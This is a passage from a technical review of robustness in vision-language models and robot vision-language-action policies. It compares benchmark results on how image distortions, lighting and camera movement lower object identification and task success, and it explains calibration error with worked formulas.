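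Saxena and colleagues suggest that patches are the reason. Darkening changes all the pixels in a patch by the same factor, so a mug's outline stays in place. Glass blur moves pixels within patches and across their borders, which produces patterns unlike those the encoder learned. In the mug example, darkening may lower both mugs' scores by similar amounts, while glass blur may lower one score much more than the other.

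The study does not test this explanation directly, but several of its other results are consistent with it. Resampling the image by a factor of six lowered scores more than any other distortion, by between 26 and 34 points for every model. Heavy JPEG compression, which leaves shapes largely in place, lowered the scores of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models by less than one point.

The strength of a distortion was also a poor guide to the harm it did. Glass blur lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by 7.0 points at the mildest setting, 5.6 at the middle one and 4.1 at the strongest, possibly because heavier smoothing hides the scrambled pixels. Depending on the model, 64 to 90 per cent of mild distortions lowered the score by one point or less.

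Real lighting changes can still alter a model's answer. Turning off a lamp also moves the shadows and makes camera noise more noticeable. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, changes in exposure flipped many of the answers about robot scenes.

### When the answer stays the same but the features move

A shift may affect the network even when the answer stays the same. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, recorded the internal state of Qwen3-VL-2B as well as its answers. They used changes much like those of Rosenfeld and colleagues, but on multiple-choice questions from another set, SEED-Bench. At least one change flipped the answer on 37.6 per cent of images, close to the earlier 36 per cent despite the different model and questions.

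Sideways shifts changed 6.2 per cent of answers, but most of this change did not show up in accuracy. In one run of 27,944 trials, 694 right answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became right, so accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

The team measured how far each change moved an image inside the network by comparing the numbers in the final layer for the original and altered versions. As a share of the typical distance between two unrelated images, the movement was about 4 per cent for sideways shifts, 9 per cent for rotation and 78 per cent for text printed across the image.

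These averages appear to include the cases in which the answer changed, but printed text changed only 19 per cent of answers. Even if each image in those cases had moved as far as an unrelated one, the images whose answers stayed the same would still have moved about 72 per cent of that distance on average.

The 78 per cent figure has other weaknesses. It comes from answers that the model worded freely, so a different choice of words adds to the distance. In Gemma-3-4B, a model from a different family, the corresponding figure was only about 18 per cent.

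Ordinary shifts cause only a small movement, but some answers still flip, as one would expect where scores are close. Wani and colleagues call the top answer's lead over its strongest rival the margin, and they treat a shrinking margin as hidden instability. In the mug example, a loss of 0.1 would halve the red mug's lead without changing the choice, and losing another 0.1 would leave the two mugs tied. The size of the movement also matters. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared activity inside a network and found that changes that flipped the answer had, on average, moved that activity further than changes that did not.

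Larger models were not reliably steadier, so a robot builder cannot count on a bigger model to fix the problem. In tests by Wani and colleagues, the share of images with at least one answer flip rose from 37.6 per cent in Qwen3-VL at 2 billion parameters to 47.6 per cent at 4 billion, although the larger model was more accurate. In Gemma 3 it rose from 47.1 per cent at 4 billion parameters to 67.1 per cent at 12 billion. Rosenfeld and colleagues, however, found that the share fell in Qwen2.5-VL, from 52 per cent at 3 billion parameters to 36 per cent at 7 billion.

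### From answering questions to finding objects

All these flip rates come from answers to questions, often a yes or no or a choice from a short list, whereas a robot needs a location. Some of the questions are still fairly close to what a robot has to work out. To find "the red mug on the left", for example, it has to recognise what an object is, what attributes it has and where it is. On SEED-Bench, sideways shifts flipped Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer at least once on 16 per cent of images for questions about what an object is, 22 per cent for questions about an object's attributes, and 26 per cent for questions about where it is.

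Open-vocabulary detectors, which draw boxes around whatever objects a text names, offer more direct evidence. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* that these detectors match the features of image regions to the features of words. Grounding DINO, the detector that mistook a screwdriver for a marker pen, uses the words at several stages, including when it selects candidate regions. A slightly lower score could therefore remove the red mug from the candidates before the detector draws its final boxes. It could also leave the blue mug's region with the higher final score, as in the example with 2.1 and 1.9.

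In *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024) tested Grounding DINO, OWL-ViT and YOLO-World on altered versions of COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. One set of tests used 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption, each at the mildest of five strengths. The team found significant changes in all three detectors' performance across the tests as a whole, which also included drawings and changed backgrounds.

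Their measure, mean average precision, is higher when a detector finds all the objects of each named type and fits the boxes tightly, so it can fall even when the detector has the right object. The strict version averages the results at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95. If a box of the right size around the 60-pixel mug shifts 6 pixels sideways, its IoU is 54/66 = 0.82, and it fails three of the ten thresholds. The box is still on the red mug, and the grasp point moves by only 8 millimetres.

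The measure can also miss a wrong choice. Chhipa and colleagues gave each detector the names of the object types in the picture, and COCO labels both a red mug and a blue mug as cups. A detector that could not tell the two mugs apart would score no lower for it.

The main reason to expect similar instability in grounding is that it shares processing steps with question answering. A VLM that both answers questions and points at objects uses the same resized image, patches and encoder for both, so a disturbance in those steps can affect either output.

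The rates may be quite different. NaturalBench contains questions that look simple but are hard for models, so near-ties are probably more common there than on a counter with a single red mug. They could be just as common on a counter with two almost identical mugs.

When a model's output is a location, its answer has flipped only if the new point lands on a different object. If the picture moves 16 pixels to the right, the correct point moves with it, so a model that returns new coordinates may still be picking the same object.

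## How much success do robots lose when the scene or camera changes?

Researchers measure how unstable perception affects a robot's performance by changing the picture or the scene and counting how many tasks the robot still completes. *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics* (Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on VIMA, a model that turns a prompt and a view of a tabletop into movements of a simulated arm. The researchers altered VIMA's input images in nine ways on four tasks, with 150 scenes for each combination. The success rate fell by an average of 29.1 percentage points, from roughly 85 to 56 per cent.

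Three of the nine changes caused most of that loss. Rotating the picture by up to 2 degrees, cropping 2 per cent off its edges and slightly warping it each lowered success by about 68 points. The other six lowered it by about 10 points on average. How far things moved in the picture does not explain the difference. In a 640-by-480 picture, shifting the image by 5 per cent of its size moves everything by 24 to 32 pixels, while a 2-degree rotation moves even the corners by only 14. Yet the shift lowered success by only 11 points.

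VIMA may also have unusual weaknesses, because it receives a map that labels each pixel with the object it belongs to. Adding a false object to that map lowered success by 24 points, while adding a white rectangle to the colour image lowered it by about 5. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the robot picked up the right object after an image shift but put it in the wrong place. In another, a false object in the map led it to pick up the wrong object.

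### Seven kinds of change on 40 tasks

Most later comparisons use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves bowls, mugs and groceries. The best VLAs now complete nearly all of the standard tasks, so *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeats LIBERO's 40 evaluation tasks with seven kinds of change. It moves the external camera, alters the lighting, blurs or fogs the images, rearranges the objects, and changes the background, the arm's starting position and the wording of the instruction.

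The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the ten models. "Noise" covers blur and fog, and "layout" means extra objects or a target in a new position.

| Model | No change | Camera | Lighting | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
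| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

Averaged over all ten models, camera changes lowered success by 62 points, noise by 40, and lighting and layout by 30 each. The models differ so much that these averages describe few of them well. Lighting changes lowered one model's success by 6 points and another's by 72. Fei and colleagues attribute much of that gap to the wrist camera, partly because some models kept working when the team blacked out the external view. Success on the unchanged tasks also did not reliably predict success after a change. π0 did better on those tasks than π0-FAST, a variant that encodes movements differently, but far worse when the camera moved.

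Many of the camera changes were large, although the abstract describes the changes as modest. The team moved the external camera 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, turned it by 2 to 10 degrees, or placed it up to twice as far away. If a camera is 0.8 metres from the counter, moving it 15 degrees around the scene shifts it about 21 centimetres, much farther than a knock to a tripod usually would.

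The published benchmark is also harder than a random sample of such changes would be. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 altered tasks, removed those that all or most of their models solved, and balanced the rest, leaving 10,030. On this final set, π0 scores 13.8 per cent under camera changes and 85.0 per cent under lighting changes, slightly different from its scores in the table.

Newer models now lose little success when the lighting changes, but they still lose a lot when the camera does. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) ran released models through the 10,030 tasks three times each. π0.5, the successor to π0, completed 96.5 per cent of the standard tasks, 96.8 per cent of those with altered lighting and 70.6 per cent of those with an altered camera. For GR00T-N1.7, an NVIDIA model, the figures were 97.9, 94.9 and 64.4 per cent. For FastWAM, which also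 learns to predict how the scene will develop, they were 96.6, 94.2 and 44.7 per cent. Across these three models, success rates fell by at most 3 percentage points with altered lighting and by 26 to 52 points with an altered camera.

### Working out relative robustness

π0 and π0-FAST start from different success rates in *LIBERO-Plus*, which makes their losses hard to compare. Relative robustness adjusts for this by measuring each model against its own normal success rate. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to compare seven VLAs under 22 changes to the images, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own position, its movements and the scene. They tested each change at three strengths on the 40 LIBERO tasks with five random seeds, which gave 13,200 altered runs per model. Including 200 unaltered runs per model, the total was 93,800.

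Under brightness changes, π0.5 succeeded in 74.0, 75.0 and 74.5 per cent of runs at the three strengths, an average of 74.5. Without any change it succeeded in 97.0 per cent, so its relative robustness was:

74.5 / 97.0 = 0.768, or 76.8 per cent

Its score for shadow changes was the same. Occlusion was the most damaging of the 22 changes. The seven models' relative robustness to it averaged 32.7 per cent and ranged from 22.8 to 44.2 per cent. In this benchmark, "occlusion" means a random polygon that covers 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the camera image, not an object in the scene. In the earlier picture of the counter, even the smallest polygon would be as large as eight or nine red mugs, and it could cover the target, the gripper, the container or bare table.

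Results again varied widely between models. Under motion blur, models kept an average of 45.9 per cent of their normal success, but one kept only 2.3 per cent and another kept 68.6 per cent.

The mildest change in brightness lowered π0.5's success by 23 points, but a change more than seven times as large lowered it by no more than that. Saving the image as a JPEG at quality 90, which few people would notice, lowered success by 22.5 points. Adding one unrelated object to the scene lowered success to 75.5 per cent, but with five such objects it was 93.0 per cent.

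Chen and colleagues do not identify a cause. If the light itself were responsible, a larger change should do more harm. Wang and colleagues also altered the lighting in their tests, and the same model did no worse. Something else about many of the altered runs probably lowers the score by about 20 points. If so, the 76.8 per cent figure overstates π0.5's sensitivity to brightness.

It is safer to compare the mildest setting with the strongest. Between those two, π0.5's success rate fell from 62.0 to 21.5 per cent under occlusion (40.5 points) and from 68.5 to 31.5 per cent when the camera shifted (37 points). It did not fall under brightness changes.

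### Moving the camera by degrees and millimetres

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the LIBERO tasks unchanged and varied only the robot's equipment. It varied 11 properties at five levels each, including camera position and angle and the calibration between camera and arm, with 500 runs for each combination of property, level and task set. The eight models, out of nine, that attempted all four task sets averaged 93.2 per cent success with no change, 91.4 at the mildest level, 76.7 at the middle level and 50.9 at the strongest.

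At the middle level, moving the external camera reduced success the most, to 44.8 per cent. The team moved it 20 degrees around the workspace, which is about 28 centimetres for a camera 0.8 metres away, and also moved it about a fifth closer or further away. Success was 59.6 per cent when they turned the camera by 10 degrees without moving it, and 89.0 per cent when they turned the wrist camera by 4 degrees and slid it by 1 centimetre.

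The smallest turn of the external camera, 2 degrees in total, is closer to what an accidental knock would do. The team split it between tilting the camera up or down, turning it left or right, and rolling it. This would move the mug in the picture of the counter by about 12 pixels sideways and 12 vertically. The next table shows two models' success rates on ten tasks in which the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket.

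| Turn of the external camera | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| 2 degrees | 98.0% | 74.6% |
| 5 degrees | 98.2% | 32.2% |
| 10 degrees | 97.2% | 21.2% |
| 25 degrees | 76.4% | 1.2% |

A turn that made almost no difference to π0.5 reduced X-VLA's success rate by nearly a quarter. But π0.5 was sensitive to movement of the wrist camera. Averaged over the four task sets, it succeeded in 91 per cent of runs when the team turned that camera by 4 degrees and slid it by 1 centimetre. When they doubled both amounts, it succeeded in 37 per cent, a drop that testing only the smaller displacement would have given little warning of.

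Moving a camera can push the target out of the picture, and then no model could find it in that view. Cui and colleagues checked for this by replaying human demonstrations through the displaced cameras. An object needed for the task never properly came into view in 5 per cent of the camera runs, which is too few to explain the losses. On one task set, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 23 per cent when the camera moved 35 degrees, although every necessary object was visible.

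The team simulated an error in the measured angle between the camera and the arm by rotating the direction of the arm's commanded movements by 10 degrees. Success fell to 75.2 per cent. Unless the robot corrects itself on the way, a 30-centimetre reach then ends about 5 centimetres off target. Most of this loss is probably due to bad aim, because the first image is identical to the one in a normal run, so nothing visual should make a model that picked the red mug before pick the blue one now.

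### Why the benchmarks disagree about what is worst

Camera changes reduce success the most in *LIBERO-Plus*, while in *LIBERO-MOR* the largest drop comes from placing a polygon over the image. In *RoboLab*'s simulated tests, successful runs usually required the wrist camera to stay close to its normal position, but the policies tolerated more movement of the external camera. At the middle level of *LIBERO-RIG*, moving the external camera reduces success more than moving the wrist camera.

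Results differ partly because the teams tested changes of different sizes. The table lists the settings from mildest to strongest, including those in *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), which tests the effect of missing, late or misleading visual information.

| Benchmark | Camera | Lighting | Hidden part of the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | External camera moved 15° to 75° around the scene, turned 2° to 10°, or placed up to twice as far away | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | – |
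| LIBERO-MOR | Turned by up to 5° and moved by up to 1 cm, rising to 15° and 5 cm | Intensity up or down by 0.1 to 0.75 in the simulator's units; separate shadow test | 10% to 40% of the image |
| LIBERO-RIG | External camera turned 2° to 25°, or moved 5° to 50° around the scene; wrist camera turned 1° to 15° and moved 2 to 30 mm | – | – |
| LIBERO-VPro | Image removed or delayed, camera not moved | – | 25% to 100% of the target |

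A "mild" camera change can mean a centimetre in one benchmark and 20 centimetres in another. The smallest camera move around the scene in *LIBERO-Plus* falls between the second and third of the five levels in *LIBERO-RIG*. Camera angle and light also have no common scale, so a team that picks larger steps for one kind of change will find that kind more harmful. Cui and colleagues warn that their levels are suitable for comparing models under the same change, but not for comparing one kind of change with another.

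Which disturbances reduce success most also depends on the models tested. Several of the ten models in *LIBERO-Plus* have no wrist camera, so their success falls sharply when anything disturbs the external view. A group of models that rely on the wrist camera, as π0.5 seems to, would give a different order.

Two benchmarks can also use similar words for different tests. In *LIBERO-MOR*, covering part of the image reduced success more than any other change. But when *LIBERO-VPro* hid between a quarter and all of the target at various points in the run, π0.5's success fell only from 97.2 to 93.4 per cent. It fell to 47.5 per cent when the benchmark hid the gripper, or the places where the gripper touches the object or puts it down. The random polygons in *LIBERO-MOR* can cover all of these. Much of the drop in success there may therefore come from hiding the gripper, although neither team tested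 this.

### Tests on real robots

Few trials have been run on real robots, but they confirm that camera changes can greatly reduce success. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports on a policy trained on several camera views and tested on three tasks. The policy succeeded in 80 of 90 trials with cameras in positions seen in training and 48 of 90 with cameras in new positions, a relative robustness (the second success rate divided by the first) of 60 per cent.

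The loss depended on the task. With the new camera positions, the robot closed a laptop lid in 26 of 30 trials, nearly as often as before, but it took headphones off a stand in only 5 of 30, down from 25. A benchmark's average therefore also depends on which tasks it includes.

*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested lighting by switching off the lamps inside a robot's enclosure, leaving only the dimmer light of the room. Success at folding a towel fell from 60 to 7 per cent for ACT, the policy without language input that Chavan and colleagues used. π0.5 was less affected, but its success fell on all three tasks. Each rate comes from 15 trials. Folding a towel is a different problem from picking one object out of several, so ACT's result shows that poor light can ruin a movement, but not how it affects the choice of object.

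*LIBERO-VPro* reports 200 trials on a real arm, with 10 for each combination of model, task and condition. Under normal conditions, π0.5 succeeded every time on both of its tasks. When the external camera's image went black, it succeeded once in 20 trials. When the target was hidden from the external camera but visible to the wrist camera, it succeeded in 3 of 10 trials on one task and none on the other. This loss was much larger than the one caused by covering the target in simulation, and *LIBERO-VPro* attributes it to the conflict between the two views.

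When the external camera's images were delayed by one planning cycle, π0.5 still succeeded in all 10 trials of a short task that only required moving a box, but in just 2 of 10 when it had to grasp an object, carry it and put it down.

### Which object did the gripper touch?

One part of *LIBERO-VPro* comes close to measuring which object the model chooses. The team added distractors to the simulated scenes and, for three kinds of distractor, recorded whether the gripper touched the target, the distractor, both or neither.

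Distractors that shared the target's category, colour, shape or use lowered π0.5's success by only 3 to 9 points. Then the team moved the target and put another object where the target normally stood. π0.5 succeeded in 22.3 per cent of these runs and OpenVLA-OFT in 4.3 per cent. The gripper also touched only the distractor much more often than it did with look-alikes, so in many of the failures the robot was going for the wrong object, in the target's usual place.

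The same problem appeared on the real arm. With another object in the target's usual place, π0.5 succeeded in 1 of 10 trials on one task and none of 10 on the other. Fei and colleagues saw a related pattern in their layout tests, where adding objects reduced several models' success only slightly but moving the target reduced it a lot.

There is no record of which object the robot chose under the lighting and camera changes described above, because *LIBERO-VPro* tests neither and the other benchmarks score only whether the robot completed the task. Anywhere from none to almost all of π0's failures under camera changes could therefore come from choosing the wrong object.

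## How much does lighting matter?

The best current vision-language-action models (VLAs) succeed almost as often when the LIBERO-Plus simulator changes the lighting. Coloured lamps have lowered real robots' success rates much more, and dim light has led some robots to pick up an object of the wrong colour. The harm depends on how the light changes the image and whether the robot needs the affected part of the image to find its target.

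### What each kind of change does to the picture

A brighter or dimmer lamp changes the exposure, the amount of light that reaches the camera's sensor. Dimming leaves outlines in place but makes dark details harder to distinguish from camera noise. Strong brightening pushes pixels to their maximum value, which turns any texture or printed label in that area flat white.

The colour of the light changes the balance of red, green and blue in an image, which shifts the colours of objects but mostly preserves their shapes. One task in *RoboLight* (2026), a dataset for robots working under controlled lighting, is to stack a red, a green and a blue cube in a fixed order. When the light matches a cube's colour, the cube can almost disappear against a pale table, because the table takes on that colour too, as it does with a red cube under red light.

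Moving a lamp changes shading and shadows. Shading helps show that a mug is round, and the edge of a shadow can look like the edge of an object. *RoboLight* tests this by having the robot hang a dark, doughnut-shaped object on a rack, both of which cast strong shadows.

Highlights, the bright reflections on glossy surfaces, usually have the colour of the lamp, not the object, so they can hide a label or a patch of paint. In another *RoboLight* task, the robot sorts silver objects from matte black ones. As the lamp gets brighter, the silver objects look very different, while the black ones barely change.

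Most instructions give more than one cue. "The red mug" gives a shape as well as a colour, so a robot that misjudges the colour can still rule out the plates. But if the instruction is "pick up the red block" and an orange block of the same size lies beside it, the robot can tell them apart only by colour.

### A red block beside an orange one

To a first approximation, a camera records this for each of red, green and blue:

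pixel value = strength of the light × share of that light the surface reflects

The table applies the formula to two invented blocks. It lists red, green and blue values, in that order, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the camera makes any corrections.

| Light | Red block | Orange block |
|---|---|---|
| White (1, 1, 1) | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.40, 0.10 |
| White at half strength (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.05 |
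| Red (1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.80, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.80, 0.04, 0.01 |
| Pink (1, 0.25, 1) | 0.80, 0.025, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |

Under white light, the red and orange blocks differ only in their green values, by 0.30. Halving the light halves that difference, but the orange block's green value is still half its red value, so its hue stays the same. Red light shrinks the difference to 0.03. Under pink light, the orange block has the same values that the red block had under white light, so a model that judged each block by its pixel colour alone would call the orange one red. The image still contains enough information to identify the blocks correctly, because the red block is redder than the orange one and a white table would look pink.

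Dim light should therefore do little harm to colour if a network compares ratios, but not every network necessarily does. *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (2026) reports that several robot policies, none of them a VLM, failed in reduced light. Two of them, DP3 and DP3-RGB, work from a point cloud, but only DP3-RGB receives the colour of each point. On two tasks in which colour marked the target, most of their failures came after they cleanly grasped the wrong object. DP3 could not identify the target because it receives no colour. DP3-RGB had succeeded at both tasks in normal light, but in dim light it picked the same objects as DP3. Another policy, built to cope with changes in brightness, still picked the red beanbag, so the dim scene contained enough colour to identify the target.

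Policies that used ordinary camera images failed differently in the same dim light, generally moving towards the right object but not securing it.

DP3 also shows a risk of making robots robust to light. A policy that ignores colour works consistently under almost any lighting, but it cannot distinguish objects that differ only in colour. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) therefore tests VLAs on two tasks, under spotlights chosen to cause errors. In the first, the robot puts a red ball in a bin (40 trials). In the second, it chooses between a red ball and a blue one that are otherwise identical (80 trials). A model that ignored colour could pass the first task but would choose correctly only about half the time in the second.

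### With the external camera blacked out

Several models in LIBERO-Plus lost only about 10 points under altered lighting. To find out why, Fei and colleagues replaced the external camera's images with black frames and left the wrist camera working. Three models still succeeded in 43.0, 43.6 and 67.3 per cent of trials. When both cameras showed only black, success fell to nearly zero.

These models can do a large share of the tasks with the wrist camera alone. Fei and colleagues conclude that this camera also explains why altered lighting causes only small losses, because its close-up view changes less than the view of the whole scene. Blacking out the external image does not test that explanation, since it leaves the wrist images untouched, while a lamp can change the images from both cameras. The simulated targets also tend to be in familiar places, so a robot may need little visual information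 to reach for them. On the real arm in *LIBERO-VPro*, π0.5 almost always failed without the external image.

Changing the lighting lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 11 percentage points with a wrist camera and by 27 points without one. If a shadow or reflection hides the target from the main camera, a wrist camera gives the robot a second view, which gets closer to the target as the hand approaches.

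The missing camera does not explain the largest losses. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA also use only the external view, and they lost 72, 57 and 50 points, far more than 27. Differences in training may account for the rest. *VLATest* (2024), an older benchmark, tested seven VLAs in another simulator, and only 61.3 per cent of test cases still succeeded after the lighting changed. Even brightening the light by a factor of less than 2.5 lowered the success rate to about 70 per cent. OpenVLA was the most robust of those seven models, but it lost more than any of the ten in LIBERO-Plus.

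### Coloured light on a real robot

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking VLA*, tested a two-armed robot with one overhead camera and a camera on each wrist under coloured light. Their VLA, ThinkingVLA, writes a short plan and generates a picture of the predicted next scene before the robot moves. It was trained on 50 demonstrations per task. The team lit the whole workspace in blue, red, pink, green or warm white and ran five trials per colour on each task, 25 in total. They ran 20 trials per task under normal light.

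| Task | What the robot has to tell apart | ThinkingVLA, normal light | ThinkingVLA, coloured light | π0.5, coloured light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a cup on a rack | Nothing | 90% | 68% | 40% |
| Place two cubes | Shapes | 85% | 80% | 60% |
| Arrange lettered blocks | Letters | 90% | 48% | 32% |
| Make breakfast | Plate, bread and cup | 70% | 52% | 28% |
| Complete an equation | Digits | 90% | 68% | 56% |

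When the lighting changed, ThinkingVLA's average success across the five tasks fell from 85 to 63 per cent. π0.5 fell from 60 to 28 per cent on the breakfast task and from 80 to 56 per cent on the equation task. In LIBERO-Plus, π0.5's success did not fall under changed lighting. That benchmark also varies the colour of the light, so colour alone cannot explain the difference between the two results. The real-robot tests used few training demonstrations, and Lu and colleagues chose colours far from any in those demonstrations.

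The team says that coloured light particularly affected the lettered blocks and the equation because the robot has to identify specific blocks in both. The results for the lettered blocks fit this explanation. Under coloured light, the robot succeeded in 12 of 25 trials, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 30 to 67 per cent, entirely below the interval of 70 to 97 per cent for normal light. But success on the equation fell by 22 points, the same as on hanging a cup, where the robot didn't have to choose between objects. So some of the loss must come from something other than identifying the object, such as judging where to grip it. The team did not report which object the robot reached for, and five trials per colour are too few to show which colour did the most harm.

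### Weak light and heavy shadow

Less extreme lighting has caused smaller drops in accuracy. In *SkillWrapper*, Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's general model GPT-5 to judge from camera images whether statements such as "the right gripper is empty" were true. They tested two lighting conditions on each of two robots, with five arrangements per condition, and averaged three runs. On the first robot, accuracy was at least 90 per cent for all six statements in both conditions. On the second, it was 100 per cent for all 12 statements in one condition, but fell to between 73 and 87 per cent for four of them in the other, where heavy shadow covered the objects.

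The average over all 12 was still 93 per cent, which doesn't show where the errors were. Three of the four statements concerned a knife or the gripper that holds it, and the fourth was about whether a slice of bread had a spread on it. A thin blade and a smear are probably harder to see in shadow than a jar.

GPT-5 did even worse in the first robot's ordinary trials, where the lighting was not deliberately changed. It was right only 60 per cent of the time about whether the gripper was empty or holding something. Yang and colleagues traced the errors to a single sponge, possibly because its colour was too close to the background. None of these tests asked GPT-5 to choose between two similar objects, so they measure how well it reads a scene under different lighting, but not how often it would pick the wrong block.

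*RAGrasp* (Zhu, He and Harder, 2026) measured grasping in weak light. The system, which uses no VLM, finds the object from colour, depth and learned image features, then adapts a grasp stored for a similar shape. The camera pointed straight down or at a tilt, and the team ran 10 trials per condition.

| Camera tilt | Normal light | Weak light |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 15° | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
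| 30° | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 45° | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that weak light adds errors at oblique angles, but the difference was only two grasps in 40. The table also held only one object, so the robot could not have picked the wrong one.

### Slight shifts in exposure

A much smaller change can alter what a VLM answers. In September 2026, *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* tested exposure shifts that make an image 37 to 57 per cent brighter or 27 to 36 per cent darker (0.45 to 0.65 EV). On science questions with pictures, these shifts flipped 9.6 per cent of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.7 per cent from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For two smaller open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the rates were 47.6 and 62.4 per cent.

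The team tried 15 shifts on each image and counted a flip if any of them changed the answer, so these rates are higher than the rate for a single shift. One random shift would change between about 0.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers, if only one of the 15 shifts flipped each affected image, and 9.6 per cent, if all of them did. The flips also clustered on certain images, as they did in the tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues. Of the 41 images where GPT-5.5's answer flipped, 31 also flipped for Qwen3-VL-8B.

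The rates given earlier for these two open models on robot scenes, 19.1 and 26.3 per cent, also count a flip if any of up to 15 shifts tried on a scene changed the model's answer. Exposure was roughly as harmful there as a smudged lens, which flipped 15.4 and 27.0 per cent of the two models' answers, or motion blur, which flipped 16.8 and 33.0 per cent. The multiple-choice questions covered topics such as depth, reach and the robot's next action.

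Many of these flips began with a near-tie between possible next words. In one robot scene, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the same text for both versions of the image until it wrote "a" for one and "another" for the other, and it then predicted different actions. Across both open models, the two most likely next words or word pieces were less than 30 percentage points apart in 93.0 per cent of the places where the texts diverged, compared with 11.7 per cent elsewhere. A VLM that reasons at length before it names an object may have more of these near-ties than one that gives a point straight away.

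### Minor on average, or only where colour does not matter?

Lighting changes now reduce average performance only slightly, both for recent VLAs in LIBERO-Plus and for the VLMs that Saxena and colleagues tested on darkened images. But an average can hide complete failure on a few tasks. If colour alone identified the target in 3 tasks out of 100, and a lamp made the robot fail all three, its success rate would fall by only 3 percentage points.

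The other interpretation is that lighting matters little only when colour does not decide the target and a second camera helps. The evidence for the colour condition is fairly good. In dim light, DP3-RGB cleanly grasped objects of the wrong colour, and under coloured lamps, ThinkingVLA's performance fell least on the task that depended on shape. But coloured light also made it harder to hang a single cup, so colour matters for more than choosing between objects.

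A second camera helps with only some lighting changes. The comparison of the two OpenVLA-OFT versions suggests that a wrist camera helps when a shadow or reflection spoils the external view. It helps much less when the light changes colour everywhere, because both cameras record the same altered colours. Lu and colleagues' robot had two wrist cameras, but π0.5's success at making breakfast still fell by more than half.

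## Why does moving the camera do so much damage?

In LIBERO-Plus, the success rates of recent VLAs fall far more when the camera changes than when the lighting does. Moving the camera shifts everything in the image and shows each object from a different side, while changing the lighting alters colours and shadows but leaves each object in place.

Moving the camera can make a robot fail in three ways. The model may pick a different object in the new image. It may pick the right object while the robot reaches to the wrong place, because the system still uses the old camera position. On a robot with several cameras, the model may pick one mug in one image and a different mug in another.

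### How two degrees become three centimetres

A modular system converts the mug's position relative to the camera into coordinates for the arm as follows:

position for the arm = R × position from the camera + t

Here R describes which way the camera points and t describes where it sits. Both come from calibration. If someone knocks the camera round by an angle θ and nobody recalibrates it, the robot keeps using the old R, and every computed point swings around the camera by the same angle. For a point at distance d, the error is:

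error = 2d × sin(θ/2)

Turning the camera by 2 degrees shifts the computed position of the mug, which is 0.8 metres away, by the 2.8 centimetres mentioned earlier (2 × 0.8 × sin 1° = 0.028 metres). A turn of 5 degrees shifts it by 7 centimetres, and 10 degrees by 14. Sliding the camera sideways by 2 centimetres moves every computed point by 2 centimetres at any distance, but the error from a turn grows with distance.

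The mug is 8 centimetres wide, so an error of 2.8 centimetres still leaves the computed point inside it, and a wide gripper might succeed. An error of 7 centimetres misses the mug. If the camera turns 10 degrees to the left, the hand goes 14 centimetres too far to the right and arrives almost exactly at the blue mug, 15 centimetres from the red one. An observer would record a wrong-object grasp even though the VLM marked the red mug correctly in both pictures. To distinguish this error from a wrong choice by the VLM, researchers have to save the marked point as well as the object the gripper touched.

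Recalibrating the camera removes this error from a modular system without any retraining.

### A policy that works out where its camera is

A VLA usually has no calibration step to repeat. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to a mismatch between input and output. The image shows the scene from the camera's position, but the VLA outputs movements relative to the robot's base. If every training image comes from one camera position, the network can learn that "left in the picture" always means the same direction for the arm. That rule is wrong once the camera moves around the robot.

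Their model, CamVLA, predicts the movement as it would look from the camera and separately estimates the camera's position and orientation from the image. It then rotates the movement into the robot's coordinates. Only the orientation matters for this step. If the hand goes from point c₀ to point c₁ as seen from the camera, the movement for the arm is:

(R × c₁ + t) − (R × c₀ + t) = R × (c₁ − c₀)

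The camera's location, t, cancels out. The team added CamVLA to two VLAs, π0 and GR00T N1.7, and tested them on five household tasks with a real arm. The robot used one external camera and no wrist camera. Training covered five camera positions. For the tests, the team rotated each of three cameras around the robot's base and ran 20 trials per task for each camera. Each figure in the table is therefore a success rate over 300 trials.

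| Camera turned by | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3% | 79.0% | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| 5° | 53.3% | 68.0% | 52.0% | 72.3% |
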